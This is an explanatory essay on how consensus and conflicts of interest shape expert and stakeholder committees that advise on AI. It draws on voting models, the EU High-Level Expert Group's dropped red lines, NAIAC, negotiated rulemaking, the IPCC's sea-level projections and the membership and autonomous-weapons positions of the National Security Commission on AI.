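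*Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) summarises Coughlan's general result that members with identical preferences can reveal everything they know under any voting rule, while members whose preferences are known to differ cannot do so under any rule. The example shows that a difference has to be large enough to change what someone wants done. For members who are unsure what the others want, Li and Suen cite examples from Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which they reveal everything under majority rule but not under unanimity. Feddersen told Chen, in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

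Coughlan's reply therefore works best for an expert panel whose members want roughly the same thing, and much less well for a multi-stakeholder committee, whose members know their interests differ.

### Why opposed members speak in broad categories

*Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001) models a committee whose members don't tell each other everything they know because their interests conflict. The committee chooses between two options, and each member has private evidence that can be anywhere from weak to strong. Members differ in how bad they think it would be to choose each option wrongly.

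A campaigner who thinks that missing a danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm will want to declare Heron unsafe once the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 10 per cent. At that point, a 10 per cent chance of missing a danger is as bad as a 90 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. A company representative who thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed danger will want to declare Heron unsafe only if the chance exceeds 90 per cent. The two would agree if the evidence were strong enough in either direction, so both have something to gain from pooling what they know.

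Suppose the campaigner and the representative told each other their exact probabilities, and the committee acted whenever the pooled figure was above 50 per cent. The campaigner could gain by rounding up and the representative by rounding down. Each would expect this and discount the other's figure, so the exact figures would no longer mean much.

Members who would exaggerate in a detailed report can still be truthful in a cruder one. If a member may say only "safe" or "unsafe", small exaggerations are impossible. At some strength of evidence of danger, the member is indifferent between the two messages. Above that point they prefer to say "unsafe" and below it "safe", so they have no reason to lie about which side they are on. In the model, these broad categories are votes. Li and Suen add that the closer the members' interests are, the more categories they can use truthfully.

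Losing detail can harm the committee's decision. Suppose the committee declares Heron unsafe only if the campaigner and the representative both vote for it. Assume that each person's own evidence is equally likely to point to any probability from 0 to 100 per cent that Heron is unsafe, and that the two sets of evidence are independent given whether Heron is in fact unsafe. The representative will then vote "unsafe" only if their own evidence puts the chance above about 90 per cent. The campaigner's vote matters only when the representative has found strong evidence, so the campaigner will vote "unsafe" whenever their own evidence puts the chance above 0.6 per cent, which is nearly always.

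Now suppose the campaigner's evidence implies a 95 per cent chance that Heron is unsafe, and the representative's implies 85 per cent. Their combined evidence implies 99 per cent, at which both would want to declare Heron unsafe. But the representative has only their own evidence to go on, because the campaigner's vote is uninformative, and so votes "safe". The committee misses a danger that all its members would have recognised if they had trusted each other's numbers. If the campaigner had wanted to act at 40 per cent instead of 10, and the representative at 60 instead of 90, they would have switched their votes at about 18 and 51 per cent, and the committee would have correctly declared Heron unsafe.

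Members of committees that mostly negotiate over text rather than vote may do something similar with words. A member who says that an AI model "raises concerns" tells colleagues which side of a line their evidence falls on, but not how far from it. This extends the theoretical model and is not a finding, and vague language has other causes, including honest uncertainty.

In Li and Suen's model, every member still prefers the committee's decision to one that a single member makes on their own evidence. They also find that a wide range of sponsors would accept a committee whose members have extreme and opposite biases, because neither side can dominate, but that its expertise is of little use to them. To get better information, a sponsor should appoint people who are less partisan than the sponsor is. That advice is awkward for a multi-stakeholder committee, where strong partisans may know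 the most about what a policy would do to the people they represent.

### Experts who want to look competent

Experts with no stake in the outcome can still care about their reputations. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005), a working paper published in revised form in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2007, works out the consequences when they do.

In their basic model, two experts must decide whether to go ahead with a project. For Heron, the project might be restricting its release, with the information available at the start favouring not restricting it. Both experts want the right decision. Each forms a private view about whether the project would be good, and they can discuss their views before they vote. A competent expert's view is always right, while an incompetent expert's is no better than a coin toss, and neither expert knows whether they are competent. Outsiders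 see the decision but never learn whether it was correct.

In Visser and Swank's model, two competent experts always agree, so disagreement proves that at least one is incompetent. If outsiders start by giving each expert a 50 per cent chance of being competent, they should raise that to 60 per cent if they learn that the two agreed and cut it to 33 per cent if they learn that the two disagreed. Both experts, including the one who lost the argument, therefore have a reason to claim afterwards that they agreed all along. Visser and Swank call this showing a united front.

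Reputation can affect the decision too. Since the initial information was against restricting Heron, the committee should restrict it only if both experts are in favour. Outsiders know this, so when the committee restricts Heron, they infer that the experts agreed, and each expert's reputation rises to 60 per cent. A decision to leave Heron alone might have followed a disagreement, so reputations fall to about 45 per cent. Experts who care enough about looking competent will therefore sometimes choose to restrict Heron even when they disagree about it.

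Members may also mislead each other. Suppose a committee of two experts can act only if both agree, and one cares much more about reputation than the other. That expert wants the surprising decision more often than the other will allow, and so has a reason to overstate the case for it in discussion. This can't happen every time, or the other expert would learn to ignore it. In larger committees, some members may exaggerate so consistently that their colleagues ignore them, and the committee loses what they know.

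In this model, concern for reputation pushes experts toward whichever decision outsiders didn't expect, so it can lead them either to play down danger or to play it up. If the initial information had favoured a restriction, leaving Heron alone would have made the experts look good.

Visser and Swank's main real-world example is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They cite a count in which dissents made up only 8 per cent of votes between 1966 and 1996, and quote Frederick Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying members should "argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public". *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) also predicts that experts who have to publish transcripts will hold private meetings beforehand so that they can disagree without being recorded.

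Low dissent is weak evidence that members are hiding disagreement, because members who persuade one another also vote the same way. Renes and Visser (2018) tested for this more directly in a laboratory experiment and found only limited evidence that people form united fronts on purpose. They also found that decisions got worse when members could not improve their reputations by talking. In theory, members have a clear incentive to hide disagreement, but how strongly they respond to it is uncertain.

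The model also fits some members better than others. Visser and Swank point out that an academic adviser may want to look like an independent thinker, and that a group's representative may want to show that they voted as the group asked. Both have a reason to disagree in public. The united front is therefore a greater worry for an expert panel than for a multi-stakeholder committee, where a campaigner who never dissented might have to justify that to the group they represent. In the private discussion, though, the campaigner has the reasons to exaggerate that Li and colleagues describe.

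Concern for reputation also motivates members to prepare. *Committees as Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2023) extends the model to members who also want to impress one another. Because colleagues can judge how well prepared a member is, each has a strong reason to gather information, when they might otherwise leave the hard reading to the rest.

### How far this applies to months of drafting

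The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment had to argue from memory, because the researchers collected the descriptions before the discussion began. They met once and had nothing at stake. Members of a safety committee can circulate papers, check a claim overnight and return to it a month later, which should make it easier to bring out unshared facts. But they have far more to get through than the experiment's 48 facts, and nobody tells them that a hidden profile exists.

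Committee members may get better at sharing facts as they get to know one another. In an experiment reported in *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, groups had to identify the suspect in a fictional crime. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups containing people who already knew each other did best when some members had important clues that others lacked. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the acquaintances pooled their information. This suggests that a committee with only a few months to report should take more care to collect evidence from each member in writing before anybody announces a view.

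The type of question also matters. Stasser and Titus limited their claims to questions of judgment, where no agreed method produces a clearly correct answer. Whether to call Heron "dangerous" is a question of judgment, but a test could settle whether outsiders can bypass its safeguards.

The voting models are further from ordinary committee work. They usually involve a single choice between two options, while a drafting committee has to settle hundreds of sentences, often without a vote. Consensus does resemble unanimity in that one objection can stop a text. A member who doubts a finding might let it through because everyone else seems convinced, without realising that some of the others are doing the same. But the calculation that produced the 29 and 81 per cent above assumes that members know the voting rule, the accuracy of everyone's evidence and how the others will behave. These models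 are therefore a safer guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The standard models also assume that members' pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given the truth. This is unrealistic when members have read many of the same reports. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, also considers the possibility that somebody has captured the panel. A captured panel is hardest to tell from an honest one when the vote is unanimous, so past a certain point more agreement can make a verdict less trustworthy. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

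Longer discussions can help members with opposed interests. Li and Suen describe work with Ettore Damiano on committees that vote repeatedly until they agree, where every member loses something with each extra round. The prospect of delay discourages members from holding out, so they reveal more of what they know in each round, and they can end up better off than after a single vote despite the delay. This wouldn't work for a member who gains from delay, such as a company that can keep selling its model until the committee reports.

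None of these models includes trade secrets, which give a developer's employee a simple reason to say less than they know. An outsider would also find it hard to tell which explanation applied to a particular committee. They would need a record of what each member knew before the first meeting, and minutes cover only what members said in meetings.

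## What does the need for consensus do to disputed safety points?

Members of a committee that works by consensus have some power to keep a passage out of its report but none to keep one in. Disputed warnings are therefore likely to weaken between drafts, even when the objections are poor. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI is a good case to study because it published both a full draft of its ethics guidelines, in December 2018, and a final version, in April 2019, and people who disagreed about the result have described how it came about. Nearly all of them were members or staff with a position to defend.

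### The members and the rule

*No red lines*, a news article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, reports that 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 if lobbying associations are included. Klöver and Fanta count only four ethics specialists, and ten organisations that work on consumer protection and civil rights.

Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that industry had too large a share of the seats. In her view, the software company SAP was represented three times: by its own AI expert, by the lobby association Digitaleurope, and by the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. Molavi (2019) also questions the group's diversity in a reply to the official who coordinated its work.

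In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, that official (Smuha, 2019) defends the requirement that the group adopt its text by consensus, arguing that it prevented any set of stakeholders from imposing its views on the rest. This is true, but a faction could still block a text. If consensus had failed, the group could have voted, with 27 of its 52 members needed for a majority. In a full vote, the 26 industry members could have blocked a passage by voting together, but they could not have passed one alone.

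The group never needed that vote. Any member could also have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did. The first page of the guidelines still has a notice that members do not necessarily agree with every statement, much like the UN panel's later "broad consensus". Smuha takes the notice to mean that members agreed to the document as a whole.

### What the draft contained

According to Klöver and Fanta, the group assigned two members to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI under any circumstances. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. The two held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of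 people by their faces, and AI systems that pass themselves off as human.

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) includes all four subjects, but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", where the group says it "did not reach agreement" on how far they raise concerns. Some of the softening had therefore happened before the public saw a draft, and only insiders can describe that stage.

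The section on these concerns shows other signs of negotiation. Earlier in the draft, the group states that governments should never systematically score citizens. A few pages later, it says such scoring endangers freedom "especially" when it is disproportionate or has no legitimate purpose, which suggests that some scoring might be acceptable. On autonomous weapons, the group warns of an uncontrollable arms race, notes that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, and supports the European Parliament's call for a binding position on them. Each statement is defensible, but the group does not explain how they fit together.

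A separate subsection dealt with longer-term concerns, and the group called it "highly controversial" in the text itself. It named three developments that seemed very distant:

- **Artificial consciousness.** AI systems with experiences of their own might suffer in large numbers, and might have to have rights.
- **Artificial moral agents.** Systems that reach moral judgments and act on them could make it hard to hold humans responsible.
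- **Self-improving general AI.** A system that builds more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

The argument for including them was that the probability might be very low but the harm could be very high. The group concluded that someone should spend money on reducing the uncertainty, and asked the public for views.

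### What changed by April

The group received more than 500 comments before it published its final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Smuha describes a process that worked well where the comments agreed. Readers had asked what to do when two principles conflict, so the group wrote a section on trade-offs. Others complained that the draft confused law with ethics and might help companies avoid regulation. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the group made obeying the law a separate condition of trustworthy AI. It also dropped the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" because people in Europe need protection from imported systems too.

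Comments on general AI and moral agents contradicted one another, and the members disagreed too. The long-term section shrank to a short paragraph and a footnote. In the paragraph, the group calls for regular assessment of long-term concerns. The main text no longer includes the three examples or the explanations of why they might be dangerous. The footnote lists examples and adds that many members think them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta write that only the footnote survived, which slightly overstates the cut.

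| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people automatically | Strong concerns unless law or core values clearly justify it | Still a "critical concern" | Bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI posing as human | People must always know what they are dealing with | Still a "critical concern" | Requires disclosure in most cases |
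| Scoring citizens | "Never" in one place, qualified in another | Still a "critical concern" | Bans harmful social scoring |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for a binding international position | Still a "critical concern" | Exempts military systems |
| Long-term risks | Own subsection with three explained examples | Short paragraph, with examples in a footnote | No ban; developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks |

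The words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear in the April text. Three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) said at the European Parliament that there were no non-negotiable red lines any more and that industry had strongly dominated the guidelines. On the same slide, he acknowledged that in some situations no trade-off is ethically acceptable. The text is firmer than his complaint suggests, because it treats human dignity as absolute and says that if developers can find no acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". The group kept this general limit but did not settle which systems it rules out, so a company could endorse the limit and still build anything on Metzinger's list.

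### Did industry do it?

Two members from different organisations blame industry for the removal of the term "red lines". Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that industry members played down the risks, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger recalls that Ala-Pietilä gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be taken out. After that, he writes, many industry representatives and other members who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing "red lines" too.

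Industry pressure is probably the main reason the phrase disappeared, although those other members complicate that explanation, as does Bergmann, a company employee who helped to draw the lines. A lobby association has an obvious reason to prefer "concerns" to prohibitions, and nobody has published an account that contradicts Pachl's, but the evidence comes from the side that lost.

On the long-term section, however, Klöver and Fanta report that the strongest opposition came from two academics, Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. They add that Floridi had recently been ready to join an ethics board at Google, so academia and industry were not entirely separate. Smuha does not mention a threat, but she confirms that the dispute was fierce. Members argued about general AI and moral agents until the last hour of their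 last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed about whether these developments could count as such risks.

Smuha adds that the divisions on the most controversial points often did not follow stakeholder groups. Her examples are general AI and the "principle of beneficence" (that AI should do good), which was in the December draft but not in the April one. In December the principle covered both wealth creation and the equal distribution of opportunity, so it is hard to guess which side would have wanted it removed. She doesn't give the red lines as an example, so her evidence does not rebut Pachl's. She also had a professional interest in showing that the Commission's process had been fair.

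The supporters of the long-term section also had allies. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, notes that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member of the group and that two of its researchers advised it. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who was not a member, writes that he worked with Metzinger on text that was left out of the guidelines. He shares Metzinger's disappointment and quotes his verdict that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

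Even so, Metzinger described the guidelines in the same sentence as a compromise he was not proud of and as the best in the world on their subject. This makes his criticism more credible, since a member who only wanted revenge would be unlikely to praise the document. Andrea Renda, who was also a member, is more enthusiastic in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He points out that organisations would test the principles in a large pilot exercise, whereas earlier codes had only listed principles. Members with different priorities could reasonably judge the same text differently.

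### Why it is easier to take a sentence out

A threat to leave works better for someone who wants a passage removed than for someone who wants it kept. If Dignum and Floridi had resigned over the long-term section, the Commission would have had to explain why two well-known ethicists had abandoned its ethics guidelines. Metzinger could have made the same threat over the section's removal, but he would have put at risk a document he thought was mostly good for the sake of a passage about events he considered very unlikely. Deleting the passage gave the objectors everything they wanted, and its supporters still had the other 40 or so pages.

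A larger committee is more likely to delete a disputed sentence. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 54 per cent in a committee of 12 but only 7 per cent in a committee of 52. If the drafters soften the sentence until each member has only a 0.5 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that it survives in the larger committee rises to 77 per cent. Real members influence one another and trade concessions, so these numbers are only illustrative, but we can see from them why someone drafting for 52 people would choose a softer word like "concerns" even if no lobbyist asked for it.

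Under the rule, an objection counts whether or not it answers the argument. Supporters of the long-term section had already conceded that its scenarios were improbable, and argued for including it because of how bad they would be. Calling the scenarios "unrealistic" disputes only their probability, which justifies removing the section only if that probability is so close to zero that the size of the harm no longer matters. The footnote gives no estimate or reasons, and only combines the differing views of "some" and "many others" in a single sentence.

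A better argument for cutting the section was that the guidelines were for people who build and use AI systems, and a hospital buying diagnostic software in 2019 could do nothing about self-improving general AI. That would have been a valid reason no matter who raised it. But it would have justified moving the passage to the group's second report, which was for governments, and it does not explain why the April text needed a footnote about who found the examples realistic.

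Lack of time also affected how the group handled disputes. It had nine months for the guidelines, six of them for the first draft, and was preparing its second report as well. Smuha writes that some members criticized this timetable. Under a deadline, a committee that cannot resolve a dispute has little choice but to shorten it. More time might have helped with the red lines, because members could have discussed exceptions case by case. It would probably have helped less with general AI, because members had no agreed evidence to work through.

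### The prohibitions come back

Two months after the guidelines, the same 52 people published their *Policy and Investment Recommendations*, with 33 recommendations for the EU and its member states. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting it, and Pachl had predicted trouble. Yet the document called for a ban on citizen scoring and limits on mass surveillance, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring*, which relies on a report in The Verge. Smuha notes that the group also asked governments to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns", and to consider making developers of high-impact systems keep records and undergo checks before release.

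Some members still found it too weak. Fanny Hidvegi of the campaign group Access Now complained that it was vague about safeguards, red lines and enforcement. But the group did agree on a prohibition under the same rules. One possible reason is that the guidelines were voluntary advice to companies, which those in the group would have had to answer for immediately, while the recommendations asked legislators to act later. Industry may also have minded the ban less because few European companies sold what it covered.

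The sponsor could then ignore the advice. After the Commission published its plans for AI legislation in February 2020, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a University of Vienna philosopher who was also a member of the group, wrote in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* that they were disappointed. In the English version, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background), they accused the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts.

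The AI Act of 2024 nevertheless bans social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. The group does not deserve all the credit, since the European Parliament and the member states negotiated over the Act for three years. But the Act's history counts against the strongest version of Metzinger's complaint, that industry uses ethical debate to delay or prevent regulation. The guidelines did not prevent legislation, though they may have delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines in time.

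### An American committee that put everything in

The US National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, faced a similar dispute and left almost nothing out. It invited two panels of experts to speak about AI safety in March 2024 and published its conclusions that May. Of its 23 members, 11 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, and another ran a software trade association.

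In its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), NAIAC calls AI safety "expansive" and includes under it weak and powerful systems, near-term and long-term risks, bias and discrimination, and the possibility that AI could help someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear catastrophe. The committee warns against "over-indexing" on any one of these and asks the US AI Safety Institute, then a new government body for testing AI, to cover them all.

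The argument for this breadth is that a model can work as its designers intended and still cause harm, for instance by writing convincing emails for fraudsters, so tests of the model alone will miss part of the risk. The committee compares AI with the Chernobyl disaster and the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, in which organisations failed as well as machinery. It also cites a finding that 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI cover only what the system can do.

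However, a new institute with a limited budget also has to know what to test first, and the committee gives it no way to choose. Members can easily agree on a list this long because it includes everyone's concerns and nobody has to accept that another member's concern matters more.

The committee does weigh one kind of risk. It describes the evidence for AI's potentially catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", citing statements by two of the invited experts, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. This may have been a fair summary in early 2024, but the committee doesn't define "speculative" or identify a test result that would change its description. It asks the government to fund more research on measuring AI risks, which is a sensible response to weak evidence.

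None of this proves that consensus was responsible. Six members, four of them from companies, contributed to the document through a working group, and a quorum of the full committee then reviewed and approved it. A quorum is the minimum attendance for a valid decision, so its approval doesn't show that all 23 members agreed. The document includes no vote count or dissent. If the committee produced an unranked list without needing everyone's consent, a mixed membership may be enough to cause the problem.

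### What American regulators learned from negotiating rules

Two committees are too few to show how often the search for agreement spoils a text, but US regulation has a longer record. Agencies there have sometimes invited companies, campaigners and state officials to negotiate the wording of a rule before the agency formally proposes it. A 1990 law set out this procedure, called negotiated rulemaking. Under that law, consensus by default means that every interest on the committee agrees. Supporters expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits, because people who had agreed to a rule would have no reason to fight it.

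In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested the claims that negotiating rules saves time and prevents lawsuits. He found that the Environmental Protection Agency took about 2.8 years to complete a negotiated rule and about 3 years to complete a conventional one. Opponents went to court over half of the agency's 12 negotiated rules, compared with about a quarter of its significant rules in general. This comparison doesn't support the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits, but it can't show that negotiation causes them, because it covers only 12 negotiated rules and agencies choose which rules to negotiate.

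Philip Harter, who had helped invent the procedure, replied in 2000 with *Assessing the Assessors*. He argued that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly and that negotiation had cut it by about a third. He also objected to counting every lawsuit alike, because some challenges to negotiated rules were minor or soon withdrawn. Much of their disagreement is about what to count, such as when a negotiation begins and whether a quickly settled suit is a failure.

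In *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making*, published the same year, Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin instead interviewed people who had taken part in eight negotiated rules and six conventional ones at the same agency. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the rule, and said they had learned more. That is a real benefit, and it fits the earlier argument that bargaining suits disagreements over values. It is weaker evidence about safety, because participants can be pleased with a rule that leaves out the hardest question. None of the three studies measured whether the negotiated rules protected people better.

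Coglianese addressed the content of agreements more directly in a later essay, *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?* He listed six pathologies of consensus:

- Negotiators choose issues they can settle over issues that matter more.
- They use vague language to cover disagreements.
- They settle for the lowest common denominator, the most that the least willing party will accept.
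- The process takes more time and money.
- It raises expectations that it can't meet.
- It creates new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat and what the agreement meant.

The EU group showed many of the faults on this list. "Critical concerns" was vague enough to satisfy both sides, the footnote on general AI was close to the least that anyone would accept, and members were soon arguing in the newspapers about what they had agreed to. But the group did not avoid hard questions at the outset, since it had commissioned the red lines itself, and it worked fast, if anything too fast. Coglianese argues from examples and does not predict how often each fault will occur, so a partial match is unsurprising.

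### The ice that the climate panel left out

Consensus can also distort a number. The standard example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Its 2007 report projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century, depending on emissions and the models. In its 2001 report, the top of the range had been 88 centimetres. The two figures covered slightly different periods and treated uncertainty differently, but many readers would have concluded that the outlook had improved.

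The evidence had become more worrying in one respect, because satellites had recently shown glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica sliding faster into the sea. The models could represent ice loss from surface melting, but they represented this sliding badly. The panel assumed that the ice would keep flowing at the rate of 1993 to 2003 and left any further acceleration out of its range of projections, because its authors could not agree on how to estimate it.

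The summary for policymakers states that its sea-level range excludes rapid changes in ice flow. It adds that the top of the range would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in line with temperature, and that even larger values were possible. But someone who wanted a single figure for the height of a sea wall would have found 59 centimetres in the table. Leaving out the unknown contribution had the same effect on the total as setting it to zero, though probably no author thought zero was the best estimate.

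Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who had worked on the panel's reports, and three colleagues criticised the decision that year in *The Limits of Consensus*. They accepted that consensus had been valuable while governments still doubted that humans were warming the planet. Once governments had accepted that, they needed to know about the worst plausible outcomes, which consensus tends to hide. Authors can usually agree on results from established models, but they find it harder to agree on evidence from the distant past, incomplete theories or expert judgment. For a process that nobody can yet model, these may be the only evidence.

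A consensus estimate is therefore most likely to leave out outcomes that are severe and poorly understood. This matters for AI safety because the EU group's three long-term examples were of this kind. The climate scientists, however, had measurements of glaciers that were already speeding up, while the EU group was discussing systems that didn't exist. That makes leaving out the ice harder to excuse, and it happened on an expert panel that included no companies or campaigners.

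*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments may affect what the panel's summaries emphasise or soften when they approve them line by line. Line-by-line approval doesn't explain the sea-level range, because the scientists had already left the acceleration out in the underlying chapter. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed panel authors for *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012). They found that these authors were less certain than their predecessors partly because new observations had undermined the old models, and partly because of how the panel had chosen its authors and divided them into writing groups. These findings make consensus one cause among several, though they aren't fully independent, since Oppenheimer was one of the original critics.

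The panel later found wording that its authors and governments could accept. Its 2021 report projected a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It added separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be excluded, because nobody understood the ice sheets well enough. Authors and governments had to agree that the evidence did not rule out two metres, but not on how likely it was.

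## What have defence advisory bodies on AI been criticised for?

Critics of American defence advisory bodies on AI have mostly objected to their membership and closed meetings, whereas the climate panel's critics read its reports closely and objected to what was missing. Few have accused the defence bodies of merely adding up members' views, and there is little evidence for that charge. The evidence on membership and secrecy is better because it includes court rulings and the bodies' own records, though several of the critics are campaign groups.

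### Fifteen commissioners and their employers

The most prominent of these bodies was the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI). The *Preface* to its 2021 final report quotes Congress's instruction to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security. Congress also asked about ethics and the risks of military use, but a commission told to advance AI was unlikely to ask whether the armed forces should use it at all.

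NSCAI lists the members with the politicians who nominated them. By background, they fall into four groups:

| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Companies that sell computing or AI to the government | Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Andrew Moore (Google Cloud) |
| Investment and philanthropy | Eric Schmidt (Schmidt Futures), Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, which invests for US intelligence agencies), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners) |
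| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien, Ken Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, William Mark, Jason Matheny |
| Former officials | Robert Work, Mignon Clyburn, Katharina McFarland |

Schmidt, the chair, had run Google until 2011 and also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a separate group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that executives on the commission came from companies that compete for defence contracts and stood to profit from its advice. A CNBC investigation, republished by Newsio (2022), found that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he was chair, but found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. Campaign for Accountability makes a more serious allegation in *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties*. It argues that emails in its possession suggest Schmidt may have improperly used commission staff to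 find people in China's AI industry he could meet privately, while he warned the public about China.

Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and the military, told Tech Policy Press that people had wrongly taken the commission's independence for granted. She sees the commission as a new version of the military-industrial complex, led by big technology companies.

These criticisms all concern who sat on the commission or how one member behaved. Asked about bias when the report came out, Horvitz pointed to the commission's outreach to academics and civil society groups, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). Chien argued that the subject needs universities, defence contractors, technology companies and small businesses. The outreach Horvitz described did not give any campaign group a vote on the commission.

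It is much harder to show that the companies changed the report. The commissioners asked for federal spending on AI research outside defence to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and firms that rent out computing power could expect to earn some of it. But university researchers would also have gained, and might well have asked for the same money. According to VentureBeat, the report also includes a warning that consolidation in the AI industry was stifling competition. Four of the industry's largest companies had little reason to want that warning included.

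The protections the commission left for later may be a better sign of who was missing from it. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told VentureBeat that the report acknowledged some of AI's dangers, but that the commissioners should have insisted on civil rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military deployed these systems widely. A civil liberties lawyer on the commission would probably have pressed that point, though one vote out of fifteen might not have been enough.

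### From working groups to a vote

Most commissioners had other jobs, so the commission relied on a large staff. NSCAI's *Staff List* names 29 people under research and analysis, almost two for each commissioner, along with managers, lawyers and 23 interns. The commission also thanks dozens of outside contributors, including Paul Scharre and Heather Roff, who had both published on autonomous weapons.

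Some of the staff came from the agencies that the commission was advising. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Ylli Bajraktari thanks government departments for lending civilian and military personnel. He had been chief of staff to the president's national security adviser. An analyst on loan from the Pentagon has a career there to return to, and so might be reluctant to criticise its procedures. This possible conflict of interest has had less attention than the executives' conflicts, perhaps because nobody makes money from it.

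Staff and commissioners at the US National Security Commission on AI divided their work into six lines of effort, and the commissioners voted on recommendations in batches. They approved 35 unanimously in the summer of 2020, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI* reports that they considered 80 recommendations later that year for an interim report and adopted nearly all of them. They approved the 756-page final report in March 2021.

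In the preface, the commissioners say they "reached consensus". The commission's press release, reprinted in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report* (2021), describes a unanimous vote, but Moore and Horvitz abstained on two of the sixteen chapters to avoid conflicts of interest. Horvitz said he had also stayed out of developing the recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector. That is a better safeguard than abstaining at the end, when a member has already had months to influence the draft. VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Catz or Jassy, although their companies sell computing services to the government too.

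### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The commissioners took a side on autonomous weapons early. Breaking Defense (2019) described their November 2019 interim report as a "full-throated" defence of autonomous military systems and noted that it did not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

The final version is more careful. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners reach four judgments:

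- Properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can be consistent with the laws of war, provided that a human commander or operator authorises their use.
- The Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that the weapons it fields are safe and reliable.
- There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
- The commission does not support a global ban.

In support of the first of these judgments, for example, they point out in the full chapter that more accurate target recognition could reduce how often soldiers misidentify targets. They oppose a ban partly because they expect Russia and China to ignore it.

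Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the first judgment with the view of campaigners who say that fully autonomous weapons can't be trusted to obey the laws of war. The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. The commissioners mean one that engineers have tested properly and a person has authorised, while the campaigners mean one that acts alone. If a commander launches a drone that chooses its own targets for two hours, the commissioners could say that a human authorised its use, and the campaigners that no human authorised the attacks. The disagreement therefore depends on how specific the authorisation has to be, which the word "authorized" leaves open.

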